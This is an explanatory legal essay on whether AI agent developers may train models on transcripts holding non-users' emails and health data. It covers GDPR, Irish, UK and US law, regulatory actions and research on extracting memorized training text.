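Nearly all of these factors count against the developer. The landlord wrote privately to one person and has no relationship with the developer. The neighbour put the note in a folder that only other residents could open.

Expectations can change, though. Someone who sends an email today probably expects the recipient's mail provider to store it and check it for spam, and may soon expect an assistant to summarise it. Training goes further because it changes the product for all of the developer's customers, a factor the Board treats as relevant when it discusses models already in use. The Board also warns that a passage in a privacy policy does not necessarily create an expectation, and the landlord has no reason to read the policy of a company the tenant uses.

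If people's interests seem to outweigh the developer's, the developer can add safeguards, but measures the law already requires do not count. Some of the safeguards the Board suggests work only if people know about the training. For example, a delay between collection and training gives people time to object, but it does not help a landlord who has never heard of the agent.

An opt-out list might work better. The Board suggests one for web scraping, where people would identify themselves on particular websites so that a developer could exclude their data. A developer could adapt this to email. The landlord would register an address, and the developer would drop messages from it before training, whichever user's mailbox they were in. This would not catch a message from the plumber that mentions the landlord by name.

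### A new purpose and a duty to give notice

The landlord wrote the emails to settle a dispute, and the GDPR restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, a controller has to consider how closely the new purpose is connected to the original, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards. The EDPB notes that these criteria may apply to AI models but does not analyse them. A dispute about rent has little to do with product development, so a developer would have to rely heavily on safeguards such as removing names.

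If the developer's documents stated that it collected the session both to provide the service and to train models, training would arguably not be a new purpose. But the developer would still need a legal basis for training, and the landlord's expectations would still count in the balancing test.

As the controller, the developer also has to tell people that it has their data. Under Article 14, which applies when the data came from someone else, it must explain who it is, why and on what legal basis it uses the data, where it got the data and what rights the person has. It must normally do so within a month.

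The controller does not have to give notice if doing so is impossible or would require disproportionate effort. It must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information the notice would have contained. In its discussion of web scraping, the Board says companies may use this exception only when they fully meet its conditions.

The developer has a fairly good argument for the exception here. Sending the landlord a notice would be technically easy because the transcript contains their email address, but it would reveal that the tenant had used an agent in their dispute. To notify everyone in every mailbox, the developer would also have to scan users' sessions for names and addresses, which would itself be intrusive.

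However, using the exception makes the legitimate interests test harder to pass. A public notice that the developer may process data about users' correspondents would not tell the landlord that these fourteen emails are in a transcript. The Board says that missing information can contribute to people not expecting a use of their data. So the exception may excuse the developer from notifying the landlord personally, but the lack of notice still affects the landlord's expectations.

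### The neighbour's medical note

Health data needs a second justification. Article 9 prohibits using special category data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not on the list. The neighbour has neither given explicit consent nor made the diagnosis public. Making it public would require a clear and deliberate choice to show it to everyone, not just a few residents.

Another exception covers data necessary for a legal claim. It might justify quoting the note in the tenant's letter if the asthma helps show how serious the damp is, but it would not justify training, which has nothing to do with the claim.

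The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment against Meta that covers cases where a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection. The Court of Justice held that if the set contains even one sensitive item, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set unless an exception applies. On a strict reading, one doctor's note could therefore make it unlawful to collect an entire session for training.

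ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that this reading would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful, because a large data set always includes some sensitive information. Developers can point to an earlier case, *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court applied the prohibition to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, after a request from the person concerned. But the comparison is not very strong, because a search engine links to pages that others have published, whereas a developer decides what goes into its training set and can filter transcripts before using them.

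### Objecting when the developer cannot find the person

If a company relies on legitimate interests to process people's data, they can object for reasons related to their own situation. The landlord, for example, could explain that the emails discuss a divorce. The company must then stop processing the data unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the landlord's. The landlord can also ask the company to erase the data if the objection succeeds or if the processing was unlawful from the start.

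A developer may be unable to find the landlord's emails in de-identified transcripts. The GDPR does not require a company to collect or keep extra information just to identify people. The company can refuse a request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person, but the person may provide more details to make identification possible.

In this case, the landlord could provide an email address and the dates of the messages. If the address is still in the transcript, the developer would struggle to show that it cannot find the messages, even if searching is inconvenient. The developer would have a stronger case if it had masked the address in its only remaining copy of the transcript.

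A developer should not benefit too much from making people hard to find. The EDPB tells authorities to check whether people can exercise the right to object in practice. If non-users have no practical way to object, an authority could find that the training fails the legitimate interests test. Developers therefore have a reason to offer something like the address list before training, when excluding an email is much easier than trying to remove its effect on a model.

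### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Deleting the transcript does not change a model that has already been trained on it. The neighbour's rights over the model depend on whether its weights contain personal data, and European authorities have given different answers to that question.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. A model splits text into tokens and learns numerical relationships between them. In Hamburg's view, these fragments and numbers no longer contain information about an identifiable person. If a model produces someone's details, that does not prove it stored them, since it may have generated a plausible sentence that happens to be true.

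On this view, training must still comply with the GDPR, and the neighbour can exercise rights over the training data and an AI system's outputs. But the model itself would contain nothing to erase, and training it unlawfully would not make using it unlawful.

The EDPB reached a different conclusion five months later. It considers that a model can "absorb" personal data into its weights, even though the weights look nothing like the original text. Data that only software can read can still be personal, depending on whether someone can get the information out again.

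The European Data Protection Board considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through questions, intentionally or not. Data protection authorities decide this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They may require stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's staff can use.

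A developer that claims its model is anonymous must provide the evidence. Authorities can examine how it chose and filtered its data, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how the model performed against known attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the documents do not support the claim, the developer may have breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

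Researchers have extracted training text from some language models, which makes Hamburg's general answer hard to defend. But this does not show that every model contains every record it was trained on. The neighbour's note might have changed the weights without leaving anything an attacker could recover. The Board's approach allows for that, but the neighbour must then rely on tests that only the developer may be able to run.

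### What the answer means for erasure

If the model contains the neighbour's data, the right to erasure can apply. An authority can also act without a request. The EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on processing and deletion of part of a data set among the possible measures. If partial deletion is impossible, an authority may order deletion of the whole data set or the model, provided this is proportionate. It can consider the cost, the seriousness of the breach and whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

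An authority would probably consider it disproportionate to order the destruction of a model used by millions of people because of a single doctor's note. It is more likely to order the developer to delete the note from its training data, block outputs that contain it and leave it out of the next model. Stronger measures would be easier to justify if the breach affected every mailbox.

If a company such as a letting agency runs a model that contains unlawfully used data, it should have made a suitable check of how the developer trained the model. The Board expects companies to look for warning signs, such as a ruling by a court or an authority against the developer. If the developer can prove that the model is anonymous, the unlawful training does not affect the model's later use, although authorities can still penalise the training. A developer that broke the law could therefore still benefit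 from the data, depending on which measures an authority chose.

### Confidentiality of communications

The landlord's emails also come under the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that EU countries implement through their own legislation. Since the end of 2020, its confidentiality rule has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as telephone networks. The rule requires countries to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the consent of "the users concerned". The plural "users" suggests that the tenant cannot consent for the landlord. Legitimate interests are not an alternative to consent under this rule.

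However, it is unclear how long the protection lasts. On one reading, it ends when a message reaches the recipient, who can then show it to others as they could a letter. An agent that opens a delivered email for the tenant would then not be intercepting anything, and only the GDPR would apply. On another reading, a message still has some protection while it is stored on a mail provider's server. This matters most for companies that run both a messaging service and an AI model, such as Google and Meta, because they handle the landlord's message before the tenant reads it.

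The directive also generally requires consent for access to information on people's devices, except where access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The tenant can consent for the laptop but not for the flatmate's phone. When the agent lists the devices on the home network, the phone may respond with its name. Lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as accessing information on the phone.

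### How strong the case for training is

A careful developer can make a reasonable argument for training on the landlord's emails. It has an interest in improving its agents, and some evidence that training on real sessions helps. It could replace identifying details, filter out health data, wait before training, let non-users register an objection and test the finished model for leaks. An email among billions of tokens changes the weights only slightly, and training on it doesn't require deciding anything about the landlord. If every correspondent had to consent, companies would struggle to improve any product that handles email, including the spam filters that protect the landlord.

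The main argument against training on the emails is that the landlord has no relationship with the developer. The EDPB sees serious risks even in scraping public web pages, because of the scale and because people may not know it is happening. Private emails raise more concern because they are not public and their senders have less reason to expect this use. The safeguards also raise the question of whether the developer needed the original emails, since a model trained on masked ones might work well enough.

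Under current law, fetching the emails to help the tenant is the easiest step to defend. Where ePrivacy rules do not prevent it, training on ordinary correspondence is arguably defensible if the developer masks it well and gives non-users a working way to object. Training on the neighbour's note in its original form is very hard to defend, because none of the exceptions for health data seems to fit.

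### How the Irish regulator applies these duties

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, often leads their supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its work on AI from 2021 to 2025, when it dealt with companies on roughly 180 AI products and services, including agents.

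Much of this supervision takes place before a product launches. It is voluntary and separate from formal investigations. Companies provide briefings and risk assessments, and the regulator comments on the design while the company can still change it. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, although the Data Protection Commission says it will intervene urgently if a company does not adequately reduce a risk.

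The regulator's priorities match the difficult points in the tenant's case. It singles out legitimate interests as a basis for AI training and the need for clear information about technology that is often opaque. It also reports improvements in how companies limit the data they use. It treats legitimate interests as something to assess, so it accepts that training without consent can be lawful, but not that every company passes the test.

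This approach can help people who will never hear about a product, because one change before launch protects every landlord and neighbour at once. But it relies on what companies disclose and gives non-users no obvious part in the discussion. The period also ended before products such as Muse and OpenAI's dots existed. The regulator expects more cases about agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had committed not to train on private communications.

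### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One of them, Article 88c, would have stated in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The EU's data protection bodies raised serious concerns about the package's changes to the GDPR, as SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports.

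The member states, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their minds about the article. They opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later draft mentioned legitimate interests only in a recital, an explanatory passage that does not create a rule by itself. In September, industry groups complained in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this did not give companies enough certainty. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* argued that a recital would not mean a return to relying on consent, but that an explicit rule would be clearer.

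The article returned in October as Article 88bis. On 21 October, the member states agreed on a text that allows companies to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the balancing test remains because it is part of that legal basis. The text also gives people the right to object to any AI processing of their personal data, whatever its legal basis.

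In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb argues that the change would automatically make AI processing lawful, even for data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. It also argues that the reference to the right to object adds nothing, which is true of training based on legitimate interests, where the right already exists. But Cornelißen's reading of the legal basis seems more convincing, since a rule that refers companies to legitimate interests normally also applies the conditions attached to them. There is still a risk that authorities and courts would take the new article as a sign that the balance should usually favour developers.

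The main effect for the landlord would be to settle that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, which is already the easiest part of the test. The neighbour could lose more because, according to Cornelißen, a new exception would cover sensitive data that remains in training data, as long as the company did not collect it on purpose. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from others.

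The exception might not cover an agent's transcripts. In May, a draft excluded data that companies collect through "prompts", according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Cornelißen does not mention this limit in the October text. If the limit remains, whether the exception covers transcripts would largely depend on what counts as a prompt. The neighbour's note was not in the tenant's request, but the program added it to the prompt it sent to the model. A company that connects its agent to millions of mailboxes would also struggle to describe all the health data in them as incidental.

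Another proposed rule concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes or invented names replace the real ones. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. This could help a lab that buys pseudonymised workplace records, but it would be less help to a developer that already holds the original emails.

None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can begin only after that.

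Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about the aim. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quotes the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, who rejects any compromise on data protection. The conservative Aura Salla argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. In October, the two negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Until Parliament and the member states agree, developers must justify training on the landlord's emails under the existing GDPR.

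## What regulators and courts have done

European rules on training leave room for argument, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission has concluded that training models on data that agents and similar tools extract from private message services does not comply with the GDPR. It called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". On 4 December 2026, it announced that several companies that had planned to train on this data had committed not to.

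Under the EDPB's more general criteria, a developer could claim a legitimate interest in training on ordinary correspondence if it masked names and let people object. The Irish regulator rejects this for private messages, but its short statement does not include its legal reasoning. One of its concerns is that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know about the agent.

The announcement is not a formal decision. It imposes no fine or order, so the companies have nothing to appeal. A court could still take a different view. The regulator says it will work to ensure the companies keep their commitments and will take further action if necessary.

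### What the Irish commitments cover

The statement does not name the companies, and the text of their commitments is not public, so the landlord cannot check whether the developer of the tenant's agent made one. The regulator gives email and direct messaging as examples of private communications, and treats special category data separately. The table shows how the regulator's statement applies to the tenant's session.

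| Material in the transcript | How the statement applies |
|---|---|
| The landlord's fourteen emails | Covered as private communications |
| A direct message from the flatmate | Covered as a private communication |
| The neighbour's medical note in the shared folder | Covered as health data, but the regulator does not mention files |
| An ordinary photograph of the damp in the same folder | Not mentioned |
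| A screenshot of the tenant's mailbox | Screen contents not mentioned, though the picture shows emails |
| The command's output, with the flatmate's phone and the visitor's laptop | Neither terminal output nor network details mentioned |
| The agent's letter, which quotes the landlord | Not mentioned |

The gap for files could produce odd results. The commitments should keep a list of complaints out of training if a resident emails it to the tenant, but they may not if the resident puts it in the shared folder, even though the resident showed it to the same few people.

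Health data is also less protected than messages. The regulator told the companies that they may not train on special category data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which the law already requires. Several companies have committed not to train on such data, but discussions about this continue.

The two kinds of commitment also require different work from a developer. The developer can exclude email by dropping everything a mail connector returns, without looking at the contents, but has to recognise a medical note from its text, because the note could be in any folder.

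It is less clear what happens to text that the agent writes. The regulator says the companies' plans involve data "extracted from private message services, through interactions with an agent", which seems broad enough to include a summary of the landlord's emails. But a company might have worded its commitment more narrowly. Anthropic's rule for connectors, for example, excludes raw content but allows training on text copied into the conversation.

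The statement covers only training. A developer could keep the commitment and still store the landlord's emails for years if it had a legal basis. The regulator says it will continue to assess other issues with agents, together with its counterparts elsewhere in Europe.

The commitments may also not cover email archives that developers buy. The regulator objects generally to training on private communications, and that objection could apply to the letting agency's old mailbox. However, the companies' plans, as the regulator describes them, concern data that an agent or similar tool extracts for a user, and a developer that bought the mailbox would not need an agent to get the emails.

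### Public posts on Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn

The regulator had been more accommodating about data that people share on social networks. In March 2024, Meta told the regulator that it planned to train a language model on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. The Data Protection Commission welcomed the pause in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). The regulator then asked the EDPB for the opinion that now guides all European authorities.

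Meta revised its plan and set 27 May 2025 as the start of training. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes. Meta had notified users in both 2024 and 2025, made its objection form easier to use and kept it open for over a year. It had also updated its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and filtering the model's outputs. Meta would not train on private posts, and users could keep older public posts out of training by making them private. The regulator required a report on how well the safeguards worked and expected it in October 2025.

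LinkedIn went through a similar process. It told the regulator its plan in March 2025 and intended to start training in early November. By then it had decided to use fewer types of personal data, from a shorter period, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). It had also improved its measures for excluding the data of members under 18 and added filters for sensitive material on certain pages and groups, including posts about trade unions. Members could opt out in their settings or through a form.

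The regulator let LinkedIn's training go ahead, deciding that it did not need to intervene further for the time being. LinkedIn had to report on its safeguards within five months of starting. The regulator emphasised that it had "not approved, or found compliant" the training, and the outcome is therefore weak support for the view that such training is lawful.

The main safeguards in both cases depended on having an account. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn could notify their users, who could then opt out through a form or a switch. If a tenant had named their landlord in a public post about damp, a notice sent to the tenant would not have reached the landlord. Still, most of the people whose public posts Meta would use had received a notice. When an agent reads a mailbox, roughly half of a conversation comes from other people, and the agent's developer may have no relationship with any of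 them.

This difference probably explains much of the change in the regulator's approach. A better objection form would not reach the landlord, and the landlord cannot make an old email private because it was already private.

### Non-users in Italy and Germany

Italy's data protection authority addressed non-users' data in one of the first European cases on ChatGPT. It temporarily restricted the service in March 2023 and in April set conditions for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had to give both users and non-users a simple way to object to the use of their data for training, and had to run a public information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

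Such a campaign suits a model trained on public web pages, where almost anyone's data might appear. It would be less useful to the landlord, who might learn that agents read people's mail but not that a particular tenant had used one. The objection tool could help more if it worked as an opt-out list for email addresses.

A German court considered non-users in 2025, when a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta from training on public posts. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis, partly because the posts were public and because of Meta's safeguards.

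The organisation had also argued that the posts contained sensitive data about people who had not written them. The court applied the reasoning of *GC and Others*, the EU judgment about search engines, and took the view that the ban on processing such data would apply to Meta only after the person concerned asked for its removal. This was a summary proceeding, so the court examined the matter less fully than it would in a trial.

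If other courts applied the same reasoning to agents, the neighbour would have little protection, because people who don't know about a transcript can't ask for anything to be removed from it. But the court was considering posts that anyone could read, whereas only a few residents could open the folder containing the neighbour's note.

Canada's privacy regulator has taken a stricter view of early training, finding that OpenAI broke privacy law when it first trained ChatGPT, as Stephenson Harwood's *Data and Cyber Update* (2026) reports. The finding shows that an authority can examine a model's training years after its release, though it does not concern agents.

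### Voluntary monitoring in the United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's own version of the GDPR and monitors consumer agents as companies introduce them. When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November 2026, it agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The scheme lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback while Meta develops the product.

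Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) reported that OpenAI's dots became available to UK subscribers on 2 December. The ICO issued a second statement that day, which KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* describes as almost identical to the ICO's statement on Muse, with the same kind of monitoring scheme. Neither statement gives a start date, a reporting schedule or a list of what would count as a problem. The ICO has not said that either product complies with the law, and it holds the companies responsible for compliance.

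Before the Muse launch, the ICO told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how the product uses their personal data. The "wider public" should include the landlord and the neighbour. Neither seems able to exercise that control, because Muse reportedly gives users' contacts no way to opt out. The ICO does not explain what would satisfy the requirement.

The Muse statement does not mention training on private messages either. So the same company could have promised the Irish regulator not to train on emails from a landlord in Dublin, but made no public promise about emails from a landlord in Belfast. The Irish commitments do not require a company to apply the same rule everywhere, though it might do so because one rule is simpler.

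The ICO handled Meta's training on public posts in a similar way. Meta paused its UK plans in June 2024 at the ICO's request and resumed them in September, after giving users a simpler way to object and more time to do so, according to the ICO (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ICO statement in response to Meta's announcement on user data* notes that the ICO did not give regulatory approval. Open Rights Group had asked the ICO to investigate and to issue a binding order against training without opt-in consent (*ICO fails UK Meta users*).

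The best argument for this approach is that it can change several products at once. Ten developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have made or promised changes to how they handle personal data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The changes include clearer information and stronger ways for people to exercise their rights. An eleventh company, xAI, was in the same programme until the ICO opened a formal investigation into its Grok chatbot.

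Even so, according to Stan, the ICO thinks developers will struggle to meet their legal duties as long as they train models as they do now, and it has raised the problem with the government. Its concern after two years of scrutiny suggests that the remaining difficulty lies in how developers train models, not just in how they explain it.

Rules for agents are still in preparation. The ICO's report on agents, *Data protection and privacy risks*, had already described identifying a controller as essential for safeguards to work. In October 2026, the ICO asked companies to submit evidence by 20 November on matters including logging, security and who counts as a controller. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The ICO's guidance on agents should follow in spring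 2027, according to a trade publication cited by KBY Technologies.

### Consent to interception in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so many disputes about recorded conversations rely on wiretap law, which legislators wrote mainly for telephones. Liability under that law depends on whether someone intercepted a communication and who agreed to the interception.

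Under the federal Wiretap Act, the consent of one party is usually enough. If a tenant lets a service record a call with a landlord, the landlord's refusal makes no difference under this law. That consent is not enough if someone intercepts the call to commit a crime or a tort, a civil wrong such as an invasion of privacy.

About a dozen states require everyone's consent to intercept or record at least some conversations. California is the most important for AI because many developers are based there and its Invasion of Privacy Act lets individuals sue for $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss. The act requires the consent of all parties to read or learn the contents of a message in transit (Section 631) or to record a confidential conversation (Section 632).

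Section 631 does not apply to the parties to a conversation, since people cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation. The landlord could not use it to sue the tenant merely for listening to their call. But if the tenant's AI service also processes the call, the court has to decide whether the service is part of the tenant's side or an outsider.

### When a service counts as an outside listener

Judges in California have answered that question in two ways. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge compared a company that recorded website visits to a tape recorder and treated it as its client's tool, because it stored the data for the client and did not use it for anything else.

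In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), Judge Charles Breyer asked instead whether the company was capable of using the data for its own purposes. He noted that section 631 has a separate clause against using intercepted information, which would be largely redundant if a company had to use the information before it counted as an outsider.

The court in *Ambriz v. Google* applied this capability test to an AI product. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu, which used Google's call-centre software. The software can talk to callers, and when a human employee takes over, it can transcribe the conversation and suggest replies. The plaintiffs said they had not agreed to Google listening.

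Google argued that it was only providing a tool, and that its contracts barred it from training on a client's data without the client's permission. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was able to use the calls to improve its models, and that they did not have to show that it had done so. The ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

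A second judge in the same district reached a similar result in August 2025. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a woman phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza, and ConverseNow's AI assistant answered. She gave it her name, address and payment details. Judge Susan Illston allowed the main wiretap claims to proceed because ConverseNow allegedly used such calls to improve its own products.

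These rulings matter for agents because the option to train on a user's sessions could itself make the developer an outsider. If the tenant has the training setting on, the developer is able to use what it receives. Under the reasoning in *Ambriz*, the developer might be an outsider even with the setting off, because it would still be technically able to train on the call. The same reasoning could apply to business accounts, even though developers promise not to train on their data by default.

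Critics of the capability test can reasonably object that it covers almost any company that processes calls on its own servers. A telephone service that stores voicemail, for example, could train a model on the messages if it broke its contracts. The tape recorder approach gives companies a reason to make binding promises, which have little legal value under a strict capability test. But a caller usually cannot see or enforce the contract between a restaurant and its software supplier.

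*Brewer v. Otter.ai* more closely resembles the situation of a non-user whose data ends up in an agent transcript. Otter makes a notetaker that joins online meetings and transcribes them. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, took part in a Zoom meeting where another participant's notetaker was present. He sued in federal court in California in August 2025, and similar suits followed.

Brewer's complaint alleges that Otter asked its account holders for permission, left them to get everyone else's, and then trained its speech recognition on the recordings. Otter's privacy policy described training on de-identified audio, but Brewer disputes that removing identifiers can replace consent. The complaint relies on the federal Wiretap Act and the California law, among others.

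The facts in the complaint closely resemble the tenancy dispute, in that one person accepts the terms, another person's words enter the record, and the company uses both people's words for training. The federal claim is harder for Brewer because the account holder's consent may be enough, unless he can show that the company intercepted the meeting to commit a tort. Under California law, he can argue that his own consent was also required. The complaint gives only his side of the case.

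### From live calls to stored email

For a wiretap claim, federal courts generally require the interception to happen during transmission, and Section 631 has a similar limit. A service that transcribes a live call receives the words as people speak them, but an agent that searches a mailbox usually reads messages that arrived days or years earlier. A wiretap claim over the agent's search could therefore fail even if a court considers the developer an outsider.

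People without Yahoo accounts sued the company in *In re Yahoo Mail Litigation* for scanning emails they had exchanged with its subscribers. In 2014, Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the federal wiretap claim because the subscribers had consented to the scanning, but she let the claim under California law continue because the non-subscribers had not. In 2013, in a case about Gmail, she had rejected Google's argument that anyone who emails a Gmail user implicitly consents to such scanning.

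The Yahoo case settled in 2016. Yahoo agreed to analyse emails for advertising only after they reached a subscriber's inbox. It would still run automated analysis on correspondents' messages, but slightly later. The settlement set no rule for other companies, though it shows how a company can respond to a wiretap claim by changing when it analyses messages instead of asking for consent.

For the landlord, the outcome could therefore depend on when and how the agent receives the message.

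| How the agent gets the landlord's words | Federal Wiretap Act | California's section 631 |
|---|---|---|
| It transcribes a live call | The tenant's consent is usually enough | The landlord's consent is also needed if the developer counts as an outsider |
| The mail provider scans an email before delivering it | The tenant's consent is usually enough | The landlord may have a claim, as in the Yahoo case |
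| It opens an old email at the tenant's request | Probably no interception | Probably no interception |
| It checks the inbox constantly and reads each new email at once | Probably no interception if delivery is complete | Less certain, because the reading comes almost at the moment of receipt |

The last row describes agents such as dots and Muse. A plaintiff could argue that an agent that reads a message within a second of its arrival is reading it while the tenant receives it. A developer would answer that the message is already in the mailbox and that the agent finds it there just as it would an old one. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), a case about website tracking, Judge Vince Chhabria read the transit requirement narrowly, called the California act's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it.

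Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages held by a mail provider from unauthorised access. It lets users authorise access to messages meant for them. This probably covers an agent that the tenant connects to the mailbox, but it may not cover one that keeps fetching mail after the tenant disconnects it.

The best argument for treating stored email like a call is that the landlord has the same privacy interest in both. A remark about a divorce is just as private in an email, and the developer can train on it just as easily. The argument against is that writers have always had less control over a letter or an email, because the recipient can keep it and show it to others. Existing wiretap law mostly follows the second view, so *Ambriz* and *Brewer* help someone whose voice an agent records more than someone whose old emails it reads.

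### What state privacy laws give a non-user

About twenty states have general privacy laws, and many apply to residents whether or not they are a company's customers. However, these laws provide only limited rights to someone whose data came from another person's account.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a large company what personal information it has about them. The right to deletion covers only information that the company collected "from the consumer", so a developer could refuse to delete the landlord's emails on the grounds that it collected them from the tenant. The act also doesn't require a company to copy, correct or delete information that it maintains on behalf of another person. A mailbox index that exists only to answer the tenant's questions might fit that exemption. A copy in a training set fits it less well, because the developer keeps that copy for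 itself.

Californians can also tell a company not to sell their information or share it for targeted advertising. Training a model on data the company already holds normally involves neither. Individuals can sue under this act only over certain data breaches, so state authorities enforce the other rights.

Virginia's law is broader in that its right to deletion covers data a company obtained about a person from elsewhere. It also requires consent to process a health diagnosis, so the neighbour could argue that the developer needed consent to process the medical note. The law is narrower in that it does not protect people acting in a commercial or employment context, which excludes the plumber and possibly the landlord. Its duties also do not restrict internal research to develop or improve products. A developer would probably describe training as such research, although the law still requires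 the processing to be necessary and proportionate.

Washington's My Health My Data Act gives the neighbour a stronger position. It allows a company to collect health data with the consent of the person the data is about, or as far as necessary to provide something *that person* requested. The neighbour did not request the tenant's letter, so on a plain reading the tenant's request does not justify collecting the note. The act also lets individuals sue. It has the same exclusion for people acting in an employment context, but that would not cover a neighbour who shares a note about asthma with other residents.

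### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A deception case usually depends on a false or misleading claim, and the landlord has probably never read the developer's claims. An unfairness case suits non-users better, because it covers substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that wider benefits do not outweigh. The landlord could not avoid the tenant's agent, but the FTC would still have to show substantial harm, which is difficult if nobody outside the company has seen the emails.

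The FTC has required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photographs, many of which presumably showed friends and relatives who had no account. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition on shoppers, most of whom did not know about it. In 2023, it agreed to delete their images and any models or algorithms developed from them.

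Both cases involved fairly specialised systems that a company could give up or rebuild. An order to delete a general model used by hundreds of millions of people would be far more costly, and harder to justify if the model's training data included only a few unlawfully used emails. The FTC would have a better case if the model could reproduce those emails.

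## Experiments on memorization and extraction

The case for deleting a model, or for treating it as containing personal data, is much stronger if someone can extract a landlord's emails or a neighbour's diagnosis from it. Researchers have tried this with models trained on emails, hospital reports and invented secrets. No one appears to have published such a test on a model trained on real agent transcripts, so the evidence about transcripts is indirect.

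### What counts as extraction

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, in which a model's weights store a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, in which that text is recovered in the model's output. A model can memorize text that nobody has managed to extract, so a failed extraction attempt does not prove that the text is absent from the model.

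The standard test is called discoverable extraction. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, define it by splitting a training text into a prefix of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $k$ tokens. If $g$ stands for the model's next $k$ tokens after a given prompt, the text is extractable when

$$g(z_1, \dots, z_a) = (z_{a+1}, \dots, z_{a+k})$$

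For the landlord's email, the prefix might end with "you can reach me on", and the test would succeed if the model continued with the right phone number.

Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time. This can miss memorized text. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation but ranked the correct 37th token second, so it picked the wrong token and diverged from the original text. When the model instead chose at random among likely tokens, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole continuation.

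People can also ask more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this probability is about 63 percent. To reach 95 percent, an attacker would need about 3,000 attempts. A tester can calculate $q$ without making these attempts, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn. If a phone number is ten tokens long and the model gives each a probability of one half, $q$ is about 0.001. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for models that don't generate text from left to right.

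Getting a thousand answers from a model is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct one. Hayes and colleagues point out that outsiders can often check a phone number or a credit card number. An outsider could ring a landlord's number to check it, for example, but couldn't easily check a diagnosis.

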